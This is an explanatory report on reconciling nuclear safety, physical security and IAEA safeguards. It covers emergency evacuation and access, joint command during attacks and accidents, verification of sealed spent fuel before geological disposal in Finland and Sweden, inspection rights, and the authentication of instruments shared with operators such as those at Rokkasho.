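The risk of theft during an evacuation is greatest where people handle weapons-usable material in small pieces. A fuel assembly at an ordinary power plant is too large for a person to conceal and carry out. For facilities with weapons-usable material, the US Code of Federal Regulations requires barriers that channel people and materials leaving the storage or processing area to exit control points, where guards can check that only authorized material leaves. A crowd running through the emergency exits bypasses these checks.

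Designers can move the search for stolen material outdoors so that it does not slow the escape. The IAEA recommends planning emergency routes that do not delay people, for example by gathering evacuees in "a safe, contained area". If this area is inside the site fence, guards can search people there after they have escaped the immediate danger. Guards also need to watch the route to it, because a thief could drop material or hand it to someone on the way.

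Searching takes time. With 200 evacuees, two search lanes and 20 seconds per person, the last one waits

*200 × 20 ÷ 2 = 2,000 seconds*

or about 33 minutes. That may be acceptable after a false alarm on a mild day, but not if a radioactive plume is drifting toward the crowd. The plan therefore needs a second assembly point in another direction, and a rule for moving people before the search is over. Injured people cannot wait at all. A guard could go with them in the ambulance and have them searched at the hospital.

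Card readers at the assembly point can serve both safety and security. The IAEA's safety advisers noted in 2010 that access records can confirm that all workers have left the plant. The readers have to be at the assembly point because people running through an emergency exit do not stop to present a card. A missing name matters for safety because the person may be injured, and for security because the person may have stayed behind on purpose.

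Radiation monitors can check evacuees for both contamination and hidden radioactive material, but shielding could hide a stolen item, and contaminated clothing could set off the monitor when the wearer has taken nothing. Facilities with material worth stealing would still have to count it before resuming normal work.

### Getting firefighters and operators in

Barriers that delay attackers also delay firefighters, medics and plant operators. In some accidents, an operator has to open a valve by hand or repair a pump outside the control room. In an attack, the guards may keep operators away from the equipment they need. The IAEA's safety advisers warn of this and add that guards' fighting positions could put safety equipment in the line of fire.

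The NRC's review of locked doors describes an incident at the Surry power station in Virginia in the 1980s, when a large pipe carrying water to the steam generators burst. Steam and water soaked a security card reader about 15 metres from the break, and key cards stopped opening doors around the plant. Staff opened the control room doors and posted guards there. One operator was briefly trapped in a stairway. The plant later installed electric override switches.

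The IAEA gives two more cases from research reactors, without naming the facilities. Most of the examples in its report are real events, but some combine similar experiences from several places.

- A fire started in a battery room at a weekend, when the operations staff who controlled access were away. The guards who responded had no key and could not break through the fire door.
- A fire started at a reactor on a campus whose entrance had a rising vehicle barrier. The head of security held the key and was off duty, so the fire truck could not get in.

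In both cases, the solution was to make sure that someone on duty could always reach a key, for example by storing one securely on the campus. The barriers could stay, because the problem was an arrangement that depended on particular people being at work.

Such accounts show that the conflict occurs, but not how often. Operators seldom publish security incidents, so there are probably more cases than the known ones. However, a committee that the NRC set up in 1982 found no clear operational safety problem caused by the agency's security requirements, only the potential for one.

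In 1986 the NRC changed its rules to let operators suspend security measures in an emergency and to require access systems designed for rapid entry and exit. By 1995 almost all US plants had mechanical keys that could override electronic locks.

NRC staff then estimated how much a failed access system could still add to the risk of core damage. They multiplied the chance that the card readers fail during an accident, the chance that the override fails too, and the chance that an operator cannot get past the locked doors before core damage begins. For the worst of four accident sequences this gave

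*1/100 × 1/100 × 12/100 = 12 in a million*

The staff also tried a figure about eight times higher, 1 in 10,000. This raised the estimated frequency of core melting at a pressurized water reactor by only about 0.2 percent. They gave the issue low priority and dropped it after another review in 2010.

The conclusion is reasonable for accidents, but the inputs are rough. The 1 in 100 figure for the card readers came from a single failure among 138 incidents in which fire protection systems had gone off. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the failures are independent, although one accident might disable the card reader and also keep people from the keys. The estimate also does not cover an attacker deliberately causing both failures.

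The NRC has no authority over working conditions other than radiological hazards, so its staff counted a locked door only for its effect on the reactor, not for the danger to an operator trapped behind it. The IAEA's safety advisers similarly recommend minimizing the overall risk to the public where safety and security cannot be reconciled. This approach works for a locked pump room, where delay could lead to a release, but it is less helpful for an exit whose main purpose is to save the workers inside.

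Besides keys, emergency crews need building layouts and the location of radioactive material. One facility in the IAEA's report keeps these sensitive details in a "target folder", locked in a secure container at the emergency centre, where crews can consult it during a response. The IAEA suggests that crew leaders could also be cleared to study the folder beforehand, so that they don't have to learn the layout during a fire. At older US plants, fire procedures must identify every route with locked doors and explain how to open them.

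### Who commands when an accident and an attack coincide

After an explosion, staff may not know for some time whether equipment failed or someone planted a bomb. WENRA's task force recommends treating events as "cause agnostic" until staff confirm what started them. The IAEA describes a research reactor where guards instead respond to every event as a possible attack, so they lose no time if it is one.

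Safety and security are compatible as long as the guards' response does not delay the rescuers. A guard who assumes an attack may close the gates just as the fire brigade arrives. Opening them without a check is also risky, because attackers could start a fire to get the gates opened. The IAEA recommends escorts for outside crews, which let the vehicles enter quickly while someone watches them.

Guards cannot escort rescuers while they are fighting off an attack. According to the IAEA, emergency plans may rely on guards to unlock doors and accompany rescuers while the security plan needs the same people elsewhere. Suppose a site has six guards on duty, defending it takes all six, and the fire plan assigns two of them to the gate. Each plan works by itself, but if a fire and an attack happen together, the site is two guards short. Planners find such a shortage only if they compare the plans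 and count the guards each one needs.

The IAEA's safety advisers recommend a single management chain within the operator's organization and one command centre for both safety and security events. Outside forces should generally consult the operator closely before acting on the site. Planners should identify in advance the situations that leave no time for consultation and write procedures for them.

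A single chain of command is hard to achieve because the operator does not command the police or the army, whose officers may know little about the reactor. The IAEA's research reactor report warns that security forces without safety training could expose themselves to radiation or cause an emergency by damaging safety equipment. Consulting the operator would give these forces its advice, but the recommendation does not specify who decides if they reject it.

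In the United States, the NRC requires that a licensed senior operator approve any suspension of security measures during certain emergencies or severe weather. This gives the decision to someone who understands what the reactor needs. But the operator may not know where any attackers are, and so depends on a reliable link to the guards' commander.

The hardest decision is whether to send unarmed people toward damaged equipment before the police have secured the area. Going too early could get them killed, and waiting too long could allow a radioactive release. The decision depends largely on how long the reactor can go without the equipment. If the fuel would overheat in eight hours, the commander can probably wait for the police, but if it would overheat in 40 minutes, someone may have to go in under armed escort. Safety analysts can work out these times in advance and give them to the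 command centre.

Police want to preserve evidence, while engineers may need to move or repair it. The IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024) gives safety top priority in such cases, with attention to preserving the scene for investigators. It also recommends having a command structure in place regardless of what started the event.

The IAEA's publications all recommend joint exercises, but these are difficult to design. The 2024 report points out that an attack in an exercise is likely to cause a radiological emergency only if the security response has failed. A scenario that lets the attackers win may not test the guards to the standard that regulators expect, but if the guards win, the safety staff may have no accident to manage. One solution would be to run the attack without deciding the outcome in advance, record the result,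 and then begin the simulated accident at a fixed time whoever won.

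## Sealed or inaccessible material and the inspector

Designers restrict access to nuclear material as well as to the rooms around it. They enclose the material in steel vessels, concrete cells and welded canisters. A leak-tight wall keeps radioactive gas and dust in, thick shielding protects workers, and the weight of both makes the contents hard to steal. But an IAEA inspector cannot rely on the operator's word and needs to see, count or measure what is inside.

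Sealing can help inspectors too, if they checked the contents first. Nobody can take fuel out of a welded vessel without cutting it, and a cut is easier to detect than a missing fuel rod. But if inspectors never checked the contents, the weld could hide dummy fuel. They therefore want to measure the material before the vessel is closed and monitor it continuously afterwards.

### Reactors and shielded cells

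The operator of an ordinary water-cooled reactor opens the vessel every year or two to replace some of the fuel, and inspectors can then count the assemblies through the water. Some small reactors would instead run for many years on one core in a sealed vessel. The IAEA working group of national regulators expects this design to make misuse of the reactor and diversion of its spent fuel harder to detect.

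If the vendor loads the fuel at a factory, that is the best place to count it. The regulators foresee difficulties when the factory and the reactor are in countries with different kinds of safeguards agreement. Nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements, under which the IAEA chooses what to inspect from a list of facilities that the state offers. If the IAEA does not inspect the factory, the fuel would already be inside a closed vessel when it reached inspectors in the receiving country.

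A core meant to last for many years also starts with more fissile material than it needs at first. The regulators warn that such a core might let a state irradiate extra material without changing the operating data that inspectors monitor. Irradiating uranium would turn some of it into plutonium. The state would still have to get the uranium into and out of the vessel, which is harder if the vessel has few openings and each is sealed.

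Coolants can hide fuel as well. Spent fuel in water gives off a faint blue light, the Cerenkov glow, which inspectors look for from above to confirm that an assembly has been in a reactor. According to the IAEA's 2018 design guide for spent fuel facilities, inspectors need clear water, a still surface, suitable lighting and a view straight down onto each assembly. Liquid sodium and lead-bismuth are opaque, so inspectors can't see the glow and would have to follow each assembly as it enters the coolant, for example with radiation detectors on the transfer machine. Even in clear water, stacking fuel to save space hides the lower layers, but inspectors can verify and seal each of these before the next layer goes on top.

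A hot cell is a heavily shielded room where staff handle very radioactive items with remote tools. Inspectors may be more interested in hot cells than in storage halls, because an operator can take a fuel assembly apart there, and a single rod is easier to conceal than a whole assembly. The shielding blocks the inspectors' view and weakens any radiation signal outside. But having few openings helps both safety and safeguards. The IAEA suggests splitting or bending ventilation ducts so that even the smallest fuel item cannot pass through. Bends also stop radiation from streaming straight out, although they make the fans work harder.

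In a molten salt reactor with liquid fuel, inspectors have no separate fuel items to count. Some of the nuclear material may plate out on surfaces inside the reactor, and operators may drain the salt into tanks. Cipiti reports that US researchers are looking at relying more on containment and less on a material balance across the reactor. Inspectors would then concentrate on the routes by which material could leave. More salt samples could improve the balance, but technicians would receive a radiation dose from taking and handling them. Safety engineers also need to know where fuel collects, since enough of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Detectors placed where fuel is likely to collect could therefore help with both safety and safeguards.

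### Spent fuel on its way into the rock

Deep disposal is the extreme case because the operator intends nobody to reach the fuel again. In October 2026 Finland's government gave the waste company Posiva the world's first licence to operate a repository for spent fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium, or about 3,300 canisters, and Posiva plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year. Posiva has not announced a start date, and Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, must carry out a final inspection before operations can start.

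An average canister would hold about two tonnes of uranium. Spent fuel is roughly one percent plutonium, so each canister would also contain about 20 kilograms of plutonium. Losing track of even one canister would matter, because that is more than two significant quantities.

In Finland, the last measurement of spent fuel before disposal takes place underwater at the interim store. *Non-Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel Prior to Geological Disposal in Finland* (Rimppi, Honkamaa and colleagues, 2025) describes two instruments mounted one above the other. One is a ring with 182 gamma-ray detectors that turn around the fuel assembly. A computer uses their readings to reconstruct a cross-section, much like a medical scan, in which an analyst can see whether a rod is missing.

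The second instrument tests for fissile material by counting neutrons under two conditions. At first, the surrounding water and plastic send neutrons back into the fuel, where they cause more fissions. Then a cadmium shield slides into place and absorbs most of the returning neutrons. The result is a ratio:

*neutron count without cadmium ÷ neutron count with cadmium*

Most of the Finnish assemblies gave a ratio between 1.03 and 1.05, compared with a theoretical value of 0.97 for fuel in which neutrons cause no further fissions. In slides from a talk with the same title, Rimppi (2025) explains that the test easily detects fissile material but less easily shows how much there is.

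Checking spent fuel for missing rods is more useful than measuring its plutonium. The IAEA puts the error in measuring plutonium or uranium in spent fuel at about 10 percent or worse, while one rod may be 1 percent of an assembly's mass or less. A state could therefore remove several rods and the loss would still fall within the measurement error. A gamma-ray scan for missing rods is weaker in the middle of the assembly, because the uranium absorbs most of the gamma rays from there. STUK and its partners have worked on this problem and tested their methods on 155 assemblies between 2017 and 2025.

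**Loading.** *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) includes a flow diagram of Sweden's design, in which the final accounting measurement comes near the start, as fuel leaves the store. The plant then dries the assemblies and loads them into a canister in a shielded cell, the last place anyone can see them. The cell should have more than one camera, and the cameras have to withstand radiation.

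Inspectors also need to check containers that are supposed to be empty. An operator could put eleven assemblies into a canister declared to hold twelve and send the twelfth away in a transport cask declared empty. The IAEA suggests an overhead camera with a view inside them.

After the operator fits the lid, welds it and tests the weld, inspectors must track a metal canister that looks like all the others. A serial number engraved on the outside would help them, but the canister has to stay leak-tight long after anyone needs to read the number, and Finch, Chernikova and colleagues warn in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* that such marks could cause corrosion.

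Their paper covers two ways to put the mark inside:

- Small cuts on the inner surface of the lid, which an ultrasonic scanner reads from outside. A reading would take about five minutes and need water or something similar between scanner and metal.
- A tungsten plate with a pattern of holes, placed between the inner iron lid and the outer copper one. A gamma detector reads the pattern by the radiation coming through, but the signal weakens as the fuel ages.

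Both were laboratory demonstrations when the paper appeared in 2018. Another option, described in Lam Redondo's *Verifying Spent Nuclear Fuel in Deep Geological Repositories*, is a laser system that records the weld's profile as a natural signature, which would change if someone opened the canister. The system adds nothing to the copper, so it is probably the easiest for safety engineers to accept.

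The canister travels to the repository in a shielded cask, and a machine lowers it into a hole in the tunnel floor. Posiva drilled its first such hole, 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres wide, in August 2026 (Nuclear News, *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository*, 2026). The operator later backfills the tunnel.

Inspectors still have to make sure that no canister is brought back up from the repository. Operators keep excavating for decades, so trucks full of rock routinely leave the site. Finch and colleagues point out that a canister could be hidden in the rubble or in a shielded cask, and that old fuel is harder to detect because it gives off less radiation. They recommend monitoring every exit with several independent methods, such as cameras, radiation detectors and scales. Scales are useful because a full canister's great weight is hard to disguise.

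Once the operator has closed the repository, the surrounding rock contains the nuclear material. Inspectors cannot put a seal on rock, so the state declares a restricted zone around the repository where nobody may dig. Seismic sensors could detect tunnelling, and inspectors can study satellite images. The zone may burden other people who want to use the land. Safeguards continue for as long as the state's agreement is in force, so somebody must be able to read the records long after the people who made them have retired.

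### If the record breaks

Losing a camera recording matters little while the fuel is still in a pool, because inspectors can measure the fuel again. Recovering from such a loss becomes harder at each later stage.

| Where the record breaks | What inspectors can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| In the storage pool | Measure the assembly underwater | Crane time and extra handling |
| On the way to the encapsulation plant | Measure it at the plant, in air | A changed neutron instrument and extra handling |
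| In the shielded cell, before welding | Return the assemblies to a measuring position | Production stops, and space may be short |
| After welding | Check the weld and the canister's identity, or have the operator open it | Opening it means a new canister and more radiation dose |
| After burial | Review the surviving records and check for digging | No new measurement of the fuel |

Rimppi and colleagues plan for the second case. The gamma scanner also works in air, so STUK can use one at the encapsulation plant if something goes wrong in transport. The neutron instrument depends on the surrounding water, so they would replace it with a standard detector or surround the fuel with plastic. They may measure fuel from the Loviisa power plant at the encapsulation plant anyway, because that fuel travels much farther than fuel from Olkiluoto, where the repository is.

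In Sweden, the long journey comes later, after the fuel is encapsulated. The encapsulation plant is to be built at the national fuel store near Oskarshamn, and the canisters will go by sea to a repository at Forsmark. A broken seal on that voyage would raise doubts about a canister that is already welded shut. This layout makes the fuel easier to track before welding, but inspectors must rely more on the seals afterwards.

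A second, independent device makes a complete loss much less likely. For material that is hard to reach, the IAEA recommends covering every plausible exit path with at least two devices that work on different principles, such as a seal and a radiation detector. In a made-up example, a single device loses its record for one canister in 1,000. Over 3,300 canisters, inspectors should expect

*3,300 × 1/1,000 = 3.3*

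losses. If a second device fails just as often, but independently, both fail for one canister in a million. The chance of this happening even once in the whole programme is then about 0.3 percent. A power cut that stops both devices would undo the advantage, so they need separate batteries.

Sealing material in smaller groups also limits how much inspectors must check when a seal breaks. If a store has ten equal sections, each sealed separately, one broken seal means checking only a tenth of the contents. The IAEA similarly treats receipt, encapsulation and disposal as separate accounting areas, so that an investigation can concentrate on the area where a loss occurred.

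### What the design answers cost

Measuring the fuel before closure is the most reliable option, and inspectors cannot return with a better instrument once the fuel is in the rock. But measurement adds a step to a process that safety engineers want to keep short, and every extra lift is another chance to drop an assembly or expose workers. The IAEA may also ask for a few working days to review the data before the operator continues. At 60 canisters a year, the plant would finish one about every six days, so a three-day review should need only a little waiting space. A backlog after a holiday or an instrument failure would need more.

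Seals are cheap, but someone has to attach them, and the lid needs a place for them. The IAEA advises building the attachment point into the structure, because inspectors may not notice if someone removes and replaces a bracket added later. On a leak-tight lid, the designer also has to avoid drilling through the barrier. One type of seal avoids this problem by replacing an ordinary lid bolt. It contains a random pattern of metal discs that an inspector reads with ultrasound, and a part that breaks when someone tries to remove the seal.

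*Safeguards by Design*, a paper by the Finnish and Belgian regulators STUK and FANC, mentions that some seals at the Olkiluoto 3 reactor are in hard-to-reach places because safeguards were considered late. If such a seal is near radioactive equipment, the inspector receives some dose on every visit. At an encapsulation plant, the operator may have to apply and remove cask seals itself, perhaps daily. Finch and colleagues thought this almost certain, although it was not the practice when they wrote. The operator is also the possible adversary and would be handling the evidence, which is a good reason to have a camera on the seal as well.

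A safeguards camera needs light, power and a clear view that no crane or scaffold can block. Its cable needs a hole in a wall that may be there to contain radioactive gas, stop radiation or delay an intruder. During construction, the builder can cast a sleeve into the concrete and seal it. Afterwards, someone has to drill through a finished safety barrier, possibly in a contaminated room, and show that the barrier still works. The IAEA therefore advises designers to provide cable routes early, even before they know the camera's exact position. Spare penetrations are useful because the building will outlast several generations of cameras, but each penetration is another possible leak to test and another opening for inspectors to watch.

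Inspectors want to see the bare ground before the concrete is poured, because a finished floor could cover an undeclared tunnel.

Safeguards plans made early may still need adjusting. According to STUK and FANC, Posiva revised its plant design twice after applying for a licence, and the detailed plan for safeguards equipment had to change as well.

The cabinet that holds the electronics for the inspectorate's cameras and detectors can be a hazard. The IAEA working group cites the case of a safeguards cabinet that breaks loose in an earthquake and hits equipment needed for safety. A designer might not think to make the cabinet earthquake-proof, because it has no safety function.

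The simplest solution is to put the cabinet where it cannot hit anything important. A separate room is also cleaner, has less radiation and is easier for technicians to reach, but it requires longer cables and perhaps another hole in a wall. If the cabinet has to stay near safety equipment, its anchors must hold in the earthquake the plant is designed for. They should also have some strength to spare, because the IAEA may replace the contents with something heavier.

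The IAEA suggests that it could itself control access to a room for the cabinet, except when the operator has to enter in an emergency. This exception lets firefighters in, but inspectors will have to check afterwards whether anyone touched the equipment.

Unattended detectors reduce inspectors' travel and radiation dose. A detector placed farther from the material is less likely to get in the way of a crane, but it receives a weaker signal. The signal from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so a detector three metres away receives one ninth of the signal it would receive at one metre.

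Sending the data out of the plant creates security risks. An attacker might get in through the connection, and live tracking of a fuel shipment would reveal its location to a thief. STUK and FANC report that strict computer security rules made sending data out difficult at Olkiluoto 3. If the operator keeps the data on site instead, inspectors have to come to collect it and will discover a failed camera only when they arrive.

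### Escorts, unannounced visits and managed access

Security staff may also keep inspectors away from material because they do not want visitors to learn where guards stand, what the alarm screens show or how the barriers work. The model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, gives inspectors defined rights and lets the state set some limits.

On a routine inspection, inspectors may see the accounting records and visit strategic points that the IAEA and the state agreed on beforehand. They may take their own measurements there and apply seals. They have to follow the site's health and safety procedures and may not operate the plant's equipment, so an inspector who wants a cask moved has to ask the operator. The state may send escorts with them, but the escorts must not delay or obstruct the work. If a site has too few escorts, it has to find more rather than make the inspectors wait.

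The IAEA normally announces routine inspections a week ahead, but the minimum notice is 24 hours for sealed stores that contain plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and for plants other than reactors that handle such material. It may also carry out some routine inspections without notice, choosing them at random. In doing so, it must take account of the operator's work programme and, where practicable, tell the state the general periods in which to expect inspections.

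Random visits matter because a state can plan around a known date. Suppose that inspectors come on 12 random days a year and that a state needs five days to remove some fuel and hide the traces. The chance that at least one visit falls within those five days is

*1 − (1 − 5/365)¹² ≈ 0.15*

or about 15 percent. If the work takes 20 days, the chance rises to about 49 percent. Barriers that slow the removal of fuel therefore help inspectors as well as guards.

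An attacker could pose as an inspector making an unannounced visit. The state approves every inspector in advance, so guards can check the name against a list and telephone the national authority. They also need to search the inspector's bags. Staff could hide something while this happens, so it helps to reduce the delay by having the list, an escort and a radiation badge ready at the gate.

The IAEA describes an arrangement that makes short delays less important. The operator regularly sends declarations of its stock to an electronic or physical "mailbox" that timestamps them and does not let the operator retract them, so staff cannot adjust the figures after learning that an inspector has arrived. The inspector, who arrives at random, compares the latest declaration with what is in the building. Short-notice visits do not work if the journey from the border takes longer than the notice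 period.

The model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, lets inspectors ask to see any place on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. The state can ask for managed access to keep information useful for making weapons from spreading, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. Managed access must still let the IAEA carry out the checks it needs to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

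For example, inspectors might ask about a locked room next to a hot cell because it is big enough for equipment that extracts plutonium. If the room contains the guards' alarm panels, staff could use managed access: they could cover the screens, put away documents and lead the inspectors along a marked path, while still letting them look behind the cabinets and wipe surfaces for dust samples. The operator could not just refuse and leave the question open. Managed access is a right of the state, so an operator with something to protect has to raise it with its government, preferably before the inspectors arrive.

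A designer can avoid some of these negotiations by keeping alarm panels and guard posts away from the rooms that inspectors are likely to visit. The IAEA working group recommends that security plans, especially for compact plants, provide for inspectors' access or, where that is impossible, another means of independent verification.

During an attack or a serious alarm, guards will keep everyone out, including inspectors. Under INFCIRC/153, if unusual circumstances call for longer limits on access, the state and the IAEA must promptly arrange another way for the agency to do its work. Cameras and seals can cover a lockdown of a day or two as long as the power and lights stay on.

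## Sharing sensors without losing independent evidence

Operators already own many of the instruments that inspectors need, such as those that weigh containers, measure tank levels and record crane movements. The IAEA can install its own instruments beside these or share one set with the operator or the national authority. Sharing saves money and space, but inspectors then depend on equipment that a possible adversary may have built, may own or can reach every day.

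### What sharing saves and what it risks

The main reason to share sensors is automation. In a modern plutonium plant, machines move the material through shielded cells and glove boxes (sealed cabinets with gloves built into the wall), and there may be no room for a second detector. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, note that shared instruments can give the IAEA data it could not get with its own instruments. The partners can also split the costs, and inspectors and technicians receive less radiation. Finch and colleagues add that the IAEA's budget has not kept pace with its workload.

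There is also a legal reason to share sensors. The model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication. But the agreement also calls for independent measurements by the IAEA, so a second scale does not count as unnecessary duplication if inspectors cannot trust the first.

The arguments against sharing sensors mostly concern what the operator could learn or change. An operator that knows a detector misses anything below 50 grams can take 40 grams at a time. If it can read the data directly, it can see how a trial removal looks to inspectors before attempting a real one. It might also alter the readings. Even if nobody cheats, other governments may doubt a finding that no material is missing if it depends on the inspected party's own equipment.

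Protecting a shared instrument may also cost more than buying a separate one. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, the inspectorates had planned to share the operator's instrument for measuring plutonium in waste drums. They dropped the plan because they could not justify the cost of authenticating the instrument (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009, *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*).

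### Why security cameras are not enough

The IAEA does not use a plant's security cameras as independent evidence, even though they already cover doors and corridors, because the people who run them work for the operator or the state. Security designers try to catch outsiders and dishonest employees, so they have to trust somebody in the control room. A government that had ordered a diversion could tell that person to delete an hour of video or replace it with an old recording.

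Tolk and Zendel explain that inspectors may still use data from untrusted equipment to check whether other information is consistent. Such data are more useful when they contradict the operator's declarations. If security video shows an undeclared truck, inspectors have a reason to investigate. They learn little from video that shows no truck, because someone could have edited it.

At Rokkasho, inspectors can use two unauthenticated operator cameras on each line to read a fuel assembly's serial number before a machine cuts it up. They also follow the assembly using separate units built into the cell walls, each with a camera and radiation detectors.

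Untrusted records are more convincing when falsifying them would take a lot of coordinated work. At a small German reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, which ran from 1971 to 1990, inspectors copied readings from paper chart recorders on 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson point out that the operator would have had to coordinate false traces on several recorders by hand. Readings that all pass through one computer are much less protected against falsification, since one program could produce a consistent set of false readings.

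### What makes shared data usable

The partners first need a written joint-use arrangement, which the head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve. It should settle who calibrates and maintains the instrument, and who may see which data and when. The IAEA wants to take part while the plant and the instrument are still being designed, because adding authentication later is expensive and sometimes impossible.

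According to *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008), every safeguards instrument needs a vulnerability study, in which IAEA experts or an outside party look for ways to cheat it. A joint-use instrument needs a second study, covering the way the partners will actually use it. In both studies, the assumed adversary is the operator with the support of its government.

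This adversary is much more capable than the attackers in a typical design basis threat. According to Tolk and Zendel, analysts assume that it knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. It can practise on a copy of the equipment, and if it damages a housing, it can manufacture an exact replacement. It also has plenty of time and can touch every cable outside the protected enclosures.

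The next step is to put the sensor, its raw-data cables, the electronics and the secret keys inside tamper-indicating enclosures. These have to show that someone got in, but they do not have to keep a determined state out. An ordinary locked cabinet is not enough, because a skilled person could open and relock it without leaving a trace. The protection also has to cover shipping, storage and installation, since someone could alter the instrument before it reaches the plant.

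Inspectors then have to examine the enclosures for damage. They need an escort each time, and sometimes scaffolding to reach surfaces near the ceiling. Designers can reduce this work by keeping the enclosures small and adding sensors that automatically report when an enclosure is opened.

Tolk and colleagues describe a plant where designers overlooked the need for tamper-indicating conduit around the long cables between the sensors and the electronics that digitized their signals. Anyone who reached a cable could have fed in a false signal. After the flaw was discovered, workers had to fit several hundred metres of conduit in the finished building. Because they could pull cable through only a limited length of conduit at a time, they also had to add sealed junction boxes, which gave inspectors more seals to check. Placing the electronics near the sensors would have avoided much of this work.

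Sensor data can travel through unprotected cables if they are digitally signed. A small computer beside the sensor uses a secret key to calculate a signature for each reading, and the inspectors' computer checks it. If anyone changes a digit on the way, the check fails. Tolk and colleagues mention at least one installation where signed data crossed the host country's network and were stored on its computers.

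A signature does not stop someone from deleting data or cutting the cable. Time stamps and numbered messages can reveal missing data but cannot restore it.

A signature also can't show that the sensor measured the right thing. An operator could put shielding in front of a radiation detector, which would then produce a correctly signed but misleading reading. Six underwater cameras therefore monitor the bays at Rokkasho where workers unload spent fuel, to confirm that the transport casks leave empty and that nobody has shielded the detectors.

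The last condition burdens the operator most. Once the IAEA has checked and sealed the instrument, the operator may not open it without an inspector present. IAEA staff maintain the security-critical parts and install software updates. A large update may require a new vulnerability study.

If a sealed sensor fails and production depends on it, the plant may have to stop until an inspector arrives. The designer can provide a sealed spare or give the operator a second sensor, but either option reduces the saving from sharing. Ehinger and Johnson recommend equipment that diagnoses its own faults and has exchangeable parts stored on site. Inspectors at the plant could then make repairs with instructions from technicians at headquarters.

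### Why the operator must declare first

Operators often want to see a shared instrument's data immediately. The IAEA may withhold the data until it receives the operator's declaration, because every measurement contains some error and an operator who knows the result can exploit that error in the declaration.

In a simple case, a store should hold 100 kilograms of plutonium, but the operator has secretly removed 3. It declares 100 kilograms without knowing what the inspectors will measure. Their instrument has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram and is as likely to read high as low. They raise an alarm if the declaration exceeds the reading by more than 3 kilograms. The difference is

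*100 − (97 + error) = 3 − error*

This is more than 3 whenever the error is negative, so the inspectors catch the operator half the time. They could catch it more often by lowering the alarm level, but would then accuse more honest operators. At 3 kilograms, with normally distributed errors, an honest and accurate declaration sets off the alarm only about once in 740 measurements.

An operator who sees the reading first can declare up to 2.9 kilograms more than the reading and always stay under the alarm.

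| Inspectors' reading | Operator declares 100 kg blind | Operator sees the reading first |
|---|---|---|
| 96 kg | Difference of 4 kg, alarm | Declares 98.9 kg and hides 1.9 kg |
| 96.5 kg | Difference of 3.5 kg, alarm | Declares 99.4 kg and hides 2.4 kg |
| 98 kg | Difference of 2 kg, no alarm | Declares 100 kg and hides all 3 kg |

In the first two rows, the operator cannot hide the whole removal. It has to put some plutonium back or write it off as a process loss, but it knows this before it commits to a figure.

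The advantage grows with repetition. If the blind operator cheats in the same way on ten separate batches, its chance of escaping every time is

*(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024*

The operator who sees each reading first never sets off this alarm. Inspectors could also look at the ten differences together, since an honest operator's differences would scatter around zero. A cheating operator who knew about this second test would have to take less material, but could adjust its figures to pass both tests.

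Delayed disclosure disadvantages honest operators, who may need the measurement to run the process. Tolk and colleagues write that joint use may not be appropriate if the delay causes operators serious problems. At a large plant, the operator's accounting system has to produce declarations quickly to keep the wait short.

The IAEA also has to prevent accidental disclosure. It treats any unencrypted data that leave a tamper-indicating enclosure as already shared. Even without seeing the readings, an operator who learns that an instrument has failed knows when to act to avoid detection by it. The designer also has to disguise the signal that a motion sensor uses to switch on a camera, because an operator who could see it could find out how slowly a person has to move to avoid triggering the camera.

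### Rokkasho

Rokkasho, in northern Japan, was the IAEA's largest attempt at joint use. Its designers planned for it to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. At roughly one percent plutonium, this would contain about 8,000 kilograms, so one significant quantity is only

*8 ÷ 8,000 = 0.1 percent*

of a year's flow. Ehinger and Johnson write that the IAEA always knew its measurements would not be sensitive enough to detect such a loss statistically. It therefore added instruments throughout the plant to check whether the operator was running it as declared.

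By 2009 the plant had more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. A forum of over 50 experts from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA had discussed the approach between 1988 and 1992. It preferred independent instruments but accepted that limited money and space would sometimes require using the operator's instruments.

The degree of independence varied with the importance of the measurement.

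| What inspectors monitor | Equipment | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 most important process tanks | Separate, authenticated pressure instruments | IAEA and state |
| 80 less important tanks | Signals split from the operator's instruments | IAEA, state and operator |
| Plutonium in the glove boxes | 142 neutron detectors | IAEA, state and operator |
| Samples of the solutions | The operator's sampling system, with added tracking | IAEA and state |

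Even the separate instruments on the 12 tanks are not completely independent. A tube releases air into the liquid, and the pressure needed to push the air out indicates the liquid's depth. The inspectorates have their own pressure instruments but connect them to the plant's tubes. These instruments achieved a volume uncertainty of 0.05 percent in tests, but a leak or blockage, accidental or deliberate, would distort the reading. On the two most critical tanks, additional instruments therefore check the airflow.

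The sampling system needed a different solution. The operator's machinery draws a little liquid from a tank into a vial and sends the vial to the laboratory through an air-driven tube at 20 metres per second. The inspectorates installed detectors along the tube to time each vial. A 200-metre trip should take about 10 seconds, so a stop to swap the vial would show up as a delay. The inspectorates also control the empty vials before they enter the system.

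The samples go to an on-site laboratory that the IAEA shares with the Japanese authorities. If it became unavailable while the plant was running, there would be too many samples to send elsewhere. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai, 2023) describes the operator's plan to let the inspectorates use its own laboratory instead. Inspectors would depend most heavily on the operator during such an outage. The operator built its laboratory for process control and its own accounting, so the partners would have to find ways to authenticate both the samples and the analysis.

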